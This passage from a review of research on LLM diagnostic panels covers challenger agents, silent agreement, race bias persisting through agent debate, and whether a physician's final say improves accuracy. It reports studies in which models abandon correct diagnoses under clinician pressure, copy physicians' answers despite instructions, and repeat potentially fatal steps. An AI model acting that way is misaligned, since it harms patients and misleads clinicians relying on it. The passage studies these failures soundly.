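| With a senior doctor | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Human doctors | 13 of 48 (27%) | 23 of 48 (48%) |

In one case, a young woman had sharp chest pain and a chest X-ray that the report described as normal. The first resident diagnosed a clot in the lung. After the discussion, the team correctly concluded that she had a collapsed lung, which the X-ray report had missed.

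The rise from 0% to 76% overstates the effect of the discussion. Ke and colleagues had told the first resident to make swift assumptions, and they counted the final answer as correct if the disease was among the team's top two diagnoses. The devil's advocate was on all three teams, so we can't tell how much it contributed. The cleanest comparison is between the two teams of four. The team with a senior doctor who raised the subject of bias got six more answers right out of 80 than the team with a specialist.

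Every discussion also began with a wrong diagnosis, so the devil's advocate had no chance to talk the panel out of a right one. Suppose instead that a panel's first answer is right in 80 of 100 cases. If the devil's advocate corrects half of the 20 wrong answers but also talks the panel out of one in eight right answers, the panel gains ten and loses ten, and is still right in 80 cases.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, avoided this problem by using exam questions that the agents could get right or wrong at first. They studied what they call silent agreement, in which agents settle on an answer without discussing, criticising or checking it. In the MedAgents and MDAgents panels, between 61% and 89% of discussions on the hard questions of two benchmarks ended that way.

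Wang and colleagues treat silent agreement as a major cause of error, but their own figures make this doubtful. With MedAgents on the MedQA benchmark, 64% of all questions ended in silent agreement, and so did 61.9% of the wrong answers. Questions that ended in silence therefore went wrong slightly less often than the others. In the other three comparisons, silence was two to seven percentage points more common among the wrong answers. The researchers report a statistically significant link for both panels, but silence may mostly mean that every agent had the same idea, right or wrong.

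One way to keep agents from merely echoing each other is to add a "catfish agent", named after the story that a catfish in a tank keeps the sardines moving. It watches the discussion for missed diagnoses, weak reasons and early agreement, and objects when it finds them. Its tone depends on how quickly the others have agreed. It may ask a gentle question when the evidence is thin, or directly attack the reasoning when everyone has agreed at once. On simple questions it only comments on the moderator's answer. On the most complex ones it can choose its own specialty and move from team to team, and the agents it challenges have to respond.

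The researchers tested parts of the design on MedQA's hard questions, using GPT-4o for every agent. They measured silence only on questions of intermediate difficulty, where agents were free not to reply.

| Design | All questions correct | Intermediate questions ending in silence | Intermediate questions correct when agents replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catfish | 36% | 21 of 34 | 5 of 13 |
| Catfish advises the moderator | 39% | 17 of 33 | 6 of 16 |
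| Catfish joins the team | 44% | 10 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
| Both, with a neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 | 15 of 33 |
| Both, with a varying tone | 50% | 6 of 35 | 16 of 29 |

A gain of 14 percentage points is substantial, and it is better evidence for an appointed challenger than the 16 misdiagnosed cases. More discussion can't fully explain the gain, because without a challenger the agents were right on only five of the 13 questions they discussed. The content of the objections probably mattered too.

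However, the catfish adds another agent and more rounds, and the study did not test an ordinary extra agent with the same amount of computation. AFlow, a system that automatically searches for a good sequence of prompts, scored 48% on the same questions with the same model and no challenger. Wang and colleagues report that the catfish corrected more answers than it spoiled, but not how many right answers it overturned.

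One example suggests that the effect of a challenge may not last. A team of agents wanted to switch a woman with diabetes and kidney disease from one of her drugs to a newer one that protects the kidneys. The catfish agent, posing as a kidney specialist, objected that her blood pressure of 140/84 was above target and needed attention first, and the team chose a blood pressure drug. A later team, which the catfish chose not to challenge, went back to the newer drug. The moderator found the correct answer only after the panel had reversed itself.

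Riccio and colleagues' panel gained more from a literature search on the gap its challenger had found than from the challenge itself. This suggests that an objection helps more when it leads to a search for facts than when it only leads to more argument.

### What consensus does to a shared bias

Agents that share a bias are unlikely to correct it in one another. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, studied this in emergency triage. They made several versions of each of 120 cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, the database that also supplied Microsoft's emergency cases, changing only the patient's stated race. Any difference in triage between versions of a case must therefore come from the stated race or from chance.

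Five agents running on the same model first each rated the case's urgency independently, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They then debated for two rounds, and a final step combined their ratings into one decision. The researchers tried five models and four patterns of communication. Depending on the pattern, each agent read all the others, read its two neighbours in a ring, read only the one before it in a chain, or communicated through a central agent.

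Before any debate, changing the patient from White to Black altered the triage rating by at least one level in 6% to 11% of readings, depending on the model. When the rating changed, the Black version was usually rated more urgent. After the debate, the Black version was still rated more urgent on average in all 20 combinations of model and pattern.

In one case, debate removed the only ratings that treated the Black and White versions of the patient equally. Working alone, three of the five agents rated the Black version one level more urgent than the White version, and the other two rated both the same. Those two had joined the majority by the first round of debate, and the team remained unanimous until the end. The agents couldn't detect this because each discussion involved only one version of the patient, and within that version the two agents looked mistaken.

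The differences are small, with none of the 20 averages reaching 0.07 of a triage level. A difference of 0.05 would arise if, for example, the label moved five patients in 100 up one level and didn't affect the others. The debate also reduced the difference in seven of the 20 combinations. Wang, Wang and Yang conclude that teams move the bias around and never remove it, which is true in that no combination brought it to zero. But their results are better evidence that debate doesn't reliably reduce the bias than that debate makes it worse.

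They also argue that a bias towards more urgent care can do harm. Emergency departments have limited staff, so seeing one patient sooner delays another, and needless tests and admissions carry risks. Other models or records could just as well produce the opposite bias.

Several obvious remedies failed. Adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or deleting every mention of race from its input, changed the average by about 0.02 at most. By then, the agents' ratings already contained the difference. Asking each agent to recognise and correct its own bias widened the difference in 17 of the 20 combinations.

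The researchers had more success when they gave each agent a different version of the patient, so that the comparison took place inside the team. When all the agents could read one another, the difference between agents that saw a Black patient and agents that saw a White one fell by 67% to 94%. In the chain, where the views never came together, it grew for three of the five models. Withholding the patient's race from every agent was simpler and worked at least as well, since the stated label then can't affect the decision, and accuracy remained about the same. Wang, Wang and Yang think giving agents different versions would still be useful when a record contains indirect clues to race, but they did not test that.

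A physician who makes the final decision is unlikely to catch this kind of error because she sees one patient at a time, and each rating looks reasonable by itself. The researchers reran part of the experiment and had the agents write out their reasons. They read 1,983 of these explanations from pairs of cases where the triage had differed, and none mentioned race. To detect the error, a hospital would have to run the complete system on matched versions of the same patients and compare the decisions.

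### Several agreeing agents and one physician

A unanimous panel can also put pressure on the person who reads its answer. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues had participants discuss social issues with either one agent or several, keeping the content of the conversation the same. People who faced several agents felt more pressure to agree and moved further towards the agents' position.

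Opinions on social issues have no correct answers, and a physician may be harder to sway on a subject she has trained in. But the experiment resembles a diagnostic panel in that the physician may respond to agreement among five agents as if five colleagues had each reached the same conclusion, even though agents that run on one model are likely to share their errors.

An agent that argues against the others could relieve some of this pressure. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model play devil's advocate in groups of people making decisions with a recommendation from an AI system. In some groups it argued against the recommendation, and in others against the majority opinion. The researchers found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on the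 AI, usually without adding much to their workload. This is a reason to have the challenger in a clinical panel argue against the agents' consensus as well as the physician's diagnosis.

A machine may also make it easier for people to object to one another. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 45 teams of four intensive care physicians and nurses treating a simulated patient in a life-threatening condition. The AI was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient and displays its data, and everyone had worked with it for at least six months. An observer coded nearly 10,000 actions, and the researchers analysed what team members did immediately after consulting the ventilator or a colleague.

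People in the better-performing teams were more likely than chance would predict to propose a new hypothesis or voice a doubt right after consulting the ventilator. Both better and worse teams were less likely than chance to propose a hypothesis after one member asked another for information. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people are less afraid of embarrassment or conflict when they can speak on the machine's behalf. A nurse who doubts the diagnosis can point to the ventilator's waveform instead of contradicting a senior physician on her own authority.

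The study doesn't show that the ventilator caused the teams to do better. The better teams neither consulted it more often nor spoke up significantly more often than the others. Part of the contrast may arise because a question to a colleague normally gets an answer, unlike a glance at a screen. The ventilator also supplied measurements rather than opinions. An agent that gives a diagnosis might provide the nurse with something to cite, or might silence her if it agrees with the senior physician.

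### How the physician's opinion steers the agents

The physician also influences the agents. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran every case 20 times in each of 21 configurations of eight models.

Each model gave a differential diagnosis and next steps after reading only the case, and also after reading the case with a clinician's reasoning. In one version of that reasoning, an expert's list included the correct disease and sensible next steps. In the other, the list omitted the correct disease, and the proposed steps were ones an inexperienced clinician might take. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis regardless.

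The models' answers nonetheless moved towards the clinician's. The proportion of answers that shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. On average, the models listed the correct disease 20.4 percentage points more often after expert input and 5.4 points less often after the misleading input. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points after the misleading input, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell.

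Lopez and colleagues point out that the expert's list contained the answer, so a model could improve by copying it. The larger gain therefore does not mean that a clinician's opinion usually helps the model. A physician who already has the correct disease on her list learns little when the model repeats it. She may even become more confident, because the copied diagnosis looks like a second opinion.

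The misleading input could also make a model repeat dangerous advice. Clinicians had rated each bad step by the harm it could do. Of the steps that could lead to a patient's death, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its runs, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11%.

In a further experiment, the researchers argued with each model after it had chosen a diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct disease if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it was right. The last column below was calculated from the published figures by dividing the first percentage by the second.

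| Model | Gave way when the clinician was right | Gave way when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 with the least reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |

The ratio measures how much a physician can learn when the model switches to her view, assuming that one of the two is right. Like the weight of evidence described earlier, it multiplies the odds that she is right. The odds hardly change when GPT-4o switches, because it would almost always have done so whether or not she was right, but they rise about fourfold when GPT-5 switches after more reasoning.

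A model that rarely changes its answer protects against a mistaken physician, but it also rejects most good corrections. Suppose a physician and a model disagree on 100 cases, and the model is right in 70 of them. If the model changes its answers at GPT-4o's rates, it ends up with the correct diagnosis in about 32 cases, because it abandons nearly all of its right answers. At the rates for GPT-5 with more reasoning, it ends up correct in about 74. If the physician is the one who is right in 70 cases, the results are about 71 for GPT-4o and 47 for GPT-5. A model that usually switches to the physician's answer is therefore useful mainly to physicians who are usually right without it.

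Lopez and colleagues also tried to reduce the harm without retraining the models. They either added a sentence to the clinician's reasoning saying she was not confident in it, or told the model that its user was inexperienced. Misleading input had cut the share of GPT-5's answers that included the correct disease from 75.5% to 65.1%. Each change eliminated that drop and kept the benefit of expert input, but neither reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

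A more successful way to block potentially fatal steps was to run each case 20 times and keep only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping about 73% of the expert's helpful steps. However, it needs 20 times the computation, and it let through about 30% of the potentially fatal steps with GPT-4o because the model repeated them consistently.

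### Arrangements that keep disagreement useful

The studies give good support for collecting everyone's first answer before anyone sees another's. The orchestrator can ask the physician and each agent for a ranked list of diagnoses, then reveal all the lists together. If the physician's first message contains her diagnosis, she may never learn what the agents would have said without it. How the order affects her own decision is a separate question.

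This conflicts with designs in which agents test the physician's hypothesis, as in evaluative AI. Splitting the roles would resolve the conflict: one agent could propose diagnoses from the findings alone, while another reads the physician's diagnosis and looks for evidence against it. No one has tested this split, and independent answers don't remove a bias that all the agents share. In the triage experiment, the agents' answers were already unequal before they talked.

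The panel should also require each objection to name a finding in the record or a test that nobody has done, so that the others can check it. AIDA's criticisms did this, and Riccio and colleagues' targeted searches achieved something similar. But no study has compared a challenger under this rule with one that may raise general doubts. Lopez and colleagues' experiment shows why checking matters. GPT-5 with the least reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician supported a wrong one with reasons consistent with the case, and in 16.5% when she merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way more often to the bare assertion. A plausible reason can mislead a panel as well as correct it, so the orchestrator should have someone verify the finding before the agents vote again.

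Keeping minority opinions visible could plausibly help, but the evidence is less direct. Nemeth's work suggests that one dissenter makes it easier for a person to disagree with a majority, and the triage debate shows that a panel can quickly lose its dissenter. A screen could show the agents' first answers beside their final consensus. MDTRoom similarly keeps the earlier rounds, though the study of it did not report diagnostic accuracy. But minority opinions are often wrong, and a physician who has to consider every one may stop reading them.

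Designers could also look for real dissent before assigning an agent to object. When agents on different models work independently, some will reach different diagnoses, and the orchestrator could ask a dissenting agent to defend its own answer. That agent would be closer to Nemeth's sincere dissenter than one instructed to object. Such a defence could help in cases like those in Yuan and colleagues' mixed panels, where two agents with the wrong diagnosis sometimes outvoted the one that was right. Designers would then need to appoint a challenger only when every agent agreed. It is unknown whether this would work better than a permanent challenger.

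To tell correction from echoing, researchers would have to report how many wrong answers each kind of challenger corrects and how many right ones it overturns. A hospital could get both counts by saving the panel's diagnosis before and after every challenge and comparing each with what the patient turned out to have.

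## Whether a human final decision improves the result

A physician who reviews a panel's answers improves the result only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. This followed from the figures for MAI-DxO, and the same reasoning applies to any panel.

### When the last word adds accuracy

Call a the probability that the panel is right. Let r be the share of its right answers that survive in the physician's final decision, and c the share of its wrong answers that she replaces with the right one. Then

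accuracy of the final decision = a × r + (1 − a) × c

A physician's final decision can lower or raise the accuracy of an AI panel that is right in 80 of 100 cases. If she keeps 90% of the panel's right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, she loses eight right diagnoses and gains six, so accuracy falls to 78%. If she keeps 95% of the right answers instead, she loses only four, and accuracy rises to 82%. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't affect these figures.

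The final decision beats the panel when (1 − a) × c is greater than a × (1 − r), which rearranges to

c / (1 − r) > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the panel is right, here 4 to 1. The left-hand side is the rate at which the physician corrects the panel's wrong answers divided by the rate at which she changes its right answers to wrong ones. This ratio is 3 in the first example and 6 in the second. Her disagreement is like a test result, which has to be strong enough evidence to outweigh the odds in the panel's favour.

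A more accurate panel is harder for a physician to improve. If the panel is right 95% of the time, it gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a physician who repairs 30% of its errors improves the result only if she spoils less than about 1.6% of its right answers. A physician who repairs 30% of errors (c) and keeps 90% of right answers (r) improves any panel whose accuracy is below c / (c + 1 − r), or 75%, and worsens any panel above that limit. If she keeps 95% of right answers, the limit rises to about 86%.

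Trusting the panel more doesn't solve this, because it tends to raise r but lower c. A physician who approves everything has an r of 1 and a c of 0, so her accuracy equals the panel's. To raise both rates, she has to tell the panel's right answers from its wrong ones. That is easier if she has information the agents lack, knows the disease better than they do, has learned where they tend to go wrong, or sees evidence she can check.

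### Both rates in a study of melanoma

Most trials report average scores, which aren't enough to calculate r and c. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) published the necessary counts in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, a response to critics of their group's study of melanoma diagnosis. In that study, 109 physicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. They assessed the same lesions twice, at least two weeks apart, once without help and once with an AI system's diagnosis and explanation. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

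| | All 109 physicians | The 15 best | The 20 weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 66.2% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| AI alone | 80.4% | 81.0% | 76.1% |
| Physicians with AI | 72.6% | 81.5% | 63.6% |
| Final answer right when the AI was right (r) | 82.0% | 91.6% | 72.9% |
| Final answer right when the AI was wrong (c) | 34.1% | 38.5% | 33.8% |

The AI's advice helped physicians on average, but their final decisions were still almost eight percentage points less accurate than the AI. They corrected 101 of its wrong answers and ended up wrong on 218 of its right ones. Their rate of correcting wrong answers was 1.9 times their rate of ending up wrong on right ones, and it needed to be about 4.1 times as high for them to match the AI.

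In 160 of those 218 losses, the physician was wrong before seeing the advice and stayed wrong. In the other 58, the physician and the AI were both right, but the physician then switched to a wrong diagnosis. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have made physicians less willing to accept the advice. Physicians may also have changed their minds for no particular reason, as people sometimes do when they read the same image weeks apart.

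The best physicians did worse after seeing the AI's diagnoses. Their errors rose from 26 to 38 out of 205, so their accuracy fell from 87% to 81%. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right diagnosis in 12 of 26 cases. *Beyond autonomy*, citing the critics' analysis, mistakenly says that skilled clinicians' accuracy fell by almost 50%, which is how much their errors rose. Even the smaller drop may exaggerate the harm, because the researchers defined this group by its high accuracy. Some of its members had probably been lucky the first time and would have scored lower on a second reading anyway.

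These 15 physicians' final decisions were about as accurate as the AI's and less accurate than their own unaided judgements. A hospital that knew who they were would have done better to let them decide without the AI's advice. Wies and colleagues point out that a clinic can't easily identify such physicians, although their experience or the number of lesions they see each week might help.

### Trials with language models

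The melanoma system had only two possible answers, but a language model that helps with a full differential diagnosis gives a physician much more to read and more ways to make a mistake. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial, tested 50 physicians on written cases. All of them had their usual resources, and some could also use GPT-4.

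Physicians' median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, gives the adjusted difference as two points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. That range includes both a useful benefit and some harm. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, well above the physicians who could consult it. But that comparison was exploratory, and the trial didn't establish why the physicians had gained so little.

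Some of the same researchers suspected that physicians had not known how to use a general chatbot. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a clinician. The physician and the model each analyse the case. The model then lists where they agree and disagree, criticises every diagnosis either of them proposed, and invites the physician to discuss them. A single model both proposes diagnoses and challenges them, as several agents do in a panel.

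Seventy physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Two physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing its source. The scale gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians with conventional resources scored 75% on average. Those who saw the model's analysis before giving their own averaged 85%, and those who saw it afterward averaged 82%.

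The model alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%, apparently the rounded median). The difference between the model and the assisted physicians was not statistically significant, and the model's average was based on only 30 answers. So this trial gives good evidence that the model helped physicians with these cases, but no evidence that adding a physician improved on the model alone.

Everett and colleagues attribute the better result to how physicians and the model worked together, because the trial used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues' trial and the model alone did about as well in both. This is plausible, though nobody randomised physicians between the two trials. In the earlier trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with about 8% in the later one, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

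The average gain also includes some losses. Among physicians who gave their own answers first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's analysis and fell in 12. The model helped mainly by preventing very poor answers. Some gains were as large as four points out of four, and only one loss exceeded one point.

In one exchange, a physician caught the model's error, as a final decision-maker should. The model had claimed that a patient had a fever. The physician pointed out that the patient's temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) was not a fever, and the model withdrew the claim. She could catch this error because the temperature was written in the case. An error about a rare disease she had never seen would have been harder to notice.

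Results also vary with the task. *Calibrated Reliance* describes a second trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case. Bokov and colleagues note that the physicians with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone in this trial either.

More recent models can produce larger gains for physicians. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 rare-disease cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mid-career physicians improved from 42% to 69% and senior ones from 59% to 83%. Part of the improvement could come from reconsidering the cases, since no group did so without the model.

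### Whose opinion should come first

Designers who worry about anchoring usually want the physician to answer before she sees the AI's answer. The trials provide only weak evidence that this makes her more accurate.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians scored three points higher overall when they saw the model's analysis first, but the confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant. Everett and colleagues suspect that a model's answer is more persuasive when the physician has not yet finished her own assessment. If so, seeing the analysis first could help when the model is usually right, because physicians would defer to it more, but it would lower accuracy with a weaker model.

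The order also changed the model's answers. In the second-opinion group, physicians pasted their own diagnoses into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it received them first, but 3% of the time when it answered first. The developers had told the model to ignore the physician's answers. A model that copies a physician is less able to correct the physician's errors, which may explain some of the difference between the two groups. The trial didn't test having the physician and the model answer independently.

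*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders using a system called PULSE. PULSE runs a medical language model on the same case eight times, groups the resulting diagnoses, searches the medical literature for the ten leading candidates, and produces a final list. This is close to pooling one model's judgements, with a literature search added.

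The test used 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. PULSE put the correct diagnosis first in 57.3% of them. Unaided junior specialists averaged 34.6% and residents 23.4%, while the one senior specialist reached 65.9%. In the serial arrangement, five junior specialists diagnosed each case, saw PULSE's answer, and then decided again. In the concurrent one, three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's answer from the start. The last two rows of the table below are calculated from the published shares of cases in which the physician and PULSE were right or wrong.

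| Range across physicians | Own diagnosis first | PULSE's answer from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 47.6–56.1% | 45.1–62.2% |
| PULSE's right answers kept (r) | 79–91% | 57–87% |
| PULSE's wrong answers repaired (c) | 0–9% | 9–40% |

All five physicians in the serial group did worse than PULSE alone. They corrected at most three of its 35 wrong answers. In the concurrent group, at least one specialist and one resident did better than PULSE, although others did much worse.

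Surprisingly, physicians who formed their own opinions first ended up agreeing with the system more closely than those who had its answer from the start. Huang and colleagues argue that a late answer from the AI strongly pushes opinions to converge, while physicians who have it from the start treat it as one source of information among several. This conflicts with Everett and colleagues' suspicion that early advice is more persuasive. But Huang and colleagues compared 11 people in groups that differed in training, so individual habits could explain the pattern as easily as the order of opinions.

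A larger body of work also tends to favour showing clinicians the case and the AI's output together. Peng Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies and found that clinicians gained more this way than when they judged the case before seeing the output, according to the abstract reproduced in a health information forum post by Fitton (2025). Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Teams of clinicians and AI rarely achieved full complementarity, in which the team uses everything that either gets right.

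The physician's own first answer is still useful, and its uses justify the extra step better than a promise of higher accuracy does. It lets a trainee practise, and the agents' answers stay independent of it if they never see it. It also gives the hospital a record for checking whether the agents helped or misled her.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the main danger to c. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many accept it.

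*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings to help them. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings without wrong advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
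|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column gives c, the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists replaced with the right rating. The radiologists did much worse with wrong advice than without it. Still, if the machine's suggestions had otherwise taken effect automatically, even the least experienced readers would have corrected a fifth of its errors. Whether that would justify giving them the final decision depends on r, the share of right suggestions they kept. The suggestions were right in 28 of 40 cases, so to improve on the machine, the inexperienced readers would have had to keep more than about 92% of the right ones, and the very experienced readers more than about 81%.

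The experiment can't show how often radiologists follow wrong advice in a hospital. A radiologist might become wary if 30% of the suggestions are wrong, but may stop checking altogether if the system errs in one case out of 200.

General practitioners showed a similar weakness in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study with fictitious AI advice about skin lesions. On everyday cases, correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%. On other cases, wrong advice lowered correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and correct management by 29, yet the practitioners' confidence rose by 5.7 points. A physician may therefore feel surer after accepting a bad answer, in which case a rule that she seek help when in doubt would not protect the patient.

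Written reasons don't reliably keep physicians from being misled by a model's biased answers. In a study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer from the model often kept a wrong diagnosis or did worse on their second attempt. Showing them the model's reasoning on a third attempt did not reduce the effect. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues that found a similar result for visual explanations.

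### Helping physicians reject the right answers less often

Dismissing good advice hurt the melanoma readers' results far more than accepting bad advice did. Explanations should raise c if they expose mistakes and r if they make sound reasoning easy to check.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some had no help, while others received GPT-4's single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

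The step-by-step argument raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help. The single diagnosis and the list raised it by 5.0 and 2.5 points, but these gains were not statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the list were also the most likely to follow GPT-4 when its first choice was wrong, doing so in 63% or 80% of cases, depending on whether its explanation was correct. Those who saw the step-by-step argument followed it in about 30% of cases, and those who saw the single diagnosis in 25% or 31%.

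This suggests that a differential diagnosis may not keep the physician's mind open. A list of five diagnoses with a sentence on each may look thorough but give her little to test. However, the format also affected GPT-4's accuracy. Its first choice was correct in 65% of cases with the list and 80% with the step-by-step argument. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step argument no longer had a significant effect. That restriction also removed many of the cases where help mattered most, so it remains unclear how much the format contributed.

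*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) re-examined 74 earlier studies of people working with AI. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in studies where participants received feedback on whether their decisions were right. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also received this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so these comparisons can't prove that feedback caused the improvement.

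The idea is still reasonable, because some of PULSE's errors followed recognisable patterns. It sometimes chose a rarer form of a disease without enough evidence, and it tended to suggest cancer, for example when a patient's high calcium was caused by immobility. A physician who had seen these errors could check such answers more closely and leave the rest unchanged, which would raise c without lowering r much. But she can learn these patterns only if someone tells her the true diagnosis, which may be made months later or at another hospital.

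### What the combined studies find

Studies compare physicians using AI with either physicians working without it or the AI alone. Most of the encouraging results come from the first comparison, but the value of a human final decision depends on the second.

The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most of the trials with language models. The average also covers people and systems of very different ability, so it doesn't rule out gains in a particular arrangement. But it is evidence against assuming that giving a person the final decision will by itself improve the result.

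*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only ten peer-reviewed ones that qualified. Two measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy in a way that allowed their results to be combined. Together, they gave an estimate that clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to show whether the model improved or reduced accuracy.

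Two other studies used broader scores for diagnosis and management. Their combined gain was 4.88 percentage points (confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12). The prediction interval, the range of results expected in a new setting, ran from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it. The search ended before the larger 2026 trials appeared, but those trials don't reverse this last finding.

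Whether a human final decision improves the result is hard to answer, partly because researchers measure different things. Strong, Rogers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025 and found inconsistent definitions of effectiveness. Most of the studies were about interpreting diagnostic material. A gain in a radiologist's accuracy on prepared scans and a gain in a physician's management score are different results, and they can't be combined into one general answer about human control.

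### What written cases leave out

Defenders of a human final decision can reply that these experiments, like the tests of MAI-DxO, leave out much of what a physician contributes, because the physician never meets the patient. Everett and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that language models may have an advantage on written cases because they were trained on many similar texts.

In a clinic, missing information could lower the panel's accuracy (a) and raise the share of its errors that a physician corrects (c). Suppose the panel's accuracy falls from 80% to 65% because the record omits important findings. A physician who keeps 90% of the panel's correct diagnoses (r) and corrects 30% of its errors would raise accuracy to 69%, although she would lower the 80% panel's accuracy to 78%. She might correct even more errors if she learned something at the bedside that the agents didn't know.

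A physician can learn things by examining the patient that the agents don't know, but this is a stronger reason for a human examination than for a human veto. If she hears a heart murmur, she can add it to the record and ask the agents to reconsider, and they may use the finding better than she does. Her veto improves accuracy mainly when she knows something that is hard to put into words or that she has no time to enter. Physicians may also check less in a busy clinic than in the study by Everett and colleagues, who reminded participants that the model could be wrong and told them to put quality above quantity.

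*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomised simulation closer to real practice, in which an AI made spoken suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. It too reports signs of overreliance, so a physician who gathers the information herself isn't necessarily protected from bad advice.

Another objection is that the patient's wishes can change which decision is right. If the 90-year-old lawyer understood the choice and preferred treatment without a biopsy, a physician who rejected a panel's plan to do a biopsy would not have made an error. But the physician's decision can't be scored as correct using an answer key with one correct diagnosis. The formula applies to such decisions only if someone first defines a right decision in terms of what the patient would accept.

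Given the reply, there is still a strong case for having the physician decide on tests and treatment with the patient, but a much weaker case that she would improve the diagnosis itself when working from the same written facts.

### From one model to a panel

Nearly all of these trials pair a physician with one model, so any conclusion about panels is an inference. A panel could change all three numbers in the formula.

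The closest direct evidence is discouraging. Physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better, and all five specialists who reviewed PULSE's answers after giving their own ended with lower scores than PULSE. Neither system gives the physician an open debate to judge. MDTRoom does, but its user study didn't report whether the final diagnoses were correct.

If a panel is more accurate than one model, the physician has fewer errors to correct, and the ones that remain may be harder to find. Suppose one model is right in 80 of 100 cases. The physician keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects six of its 20 errors, so the final accuracy is 82%. Now suppose a challenger agent joins the model and corrects five of those six errors before she sees the cases. The panel is right in 85 cases, but she can correct only one of its errors. If she still discards 5% of the right answers,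 the final accuracy is just under 82%. Her review raised the single model's accuracy by two points but lowers the panel's by about three, with no change in her skill.

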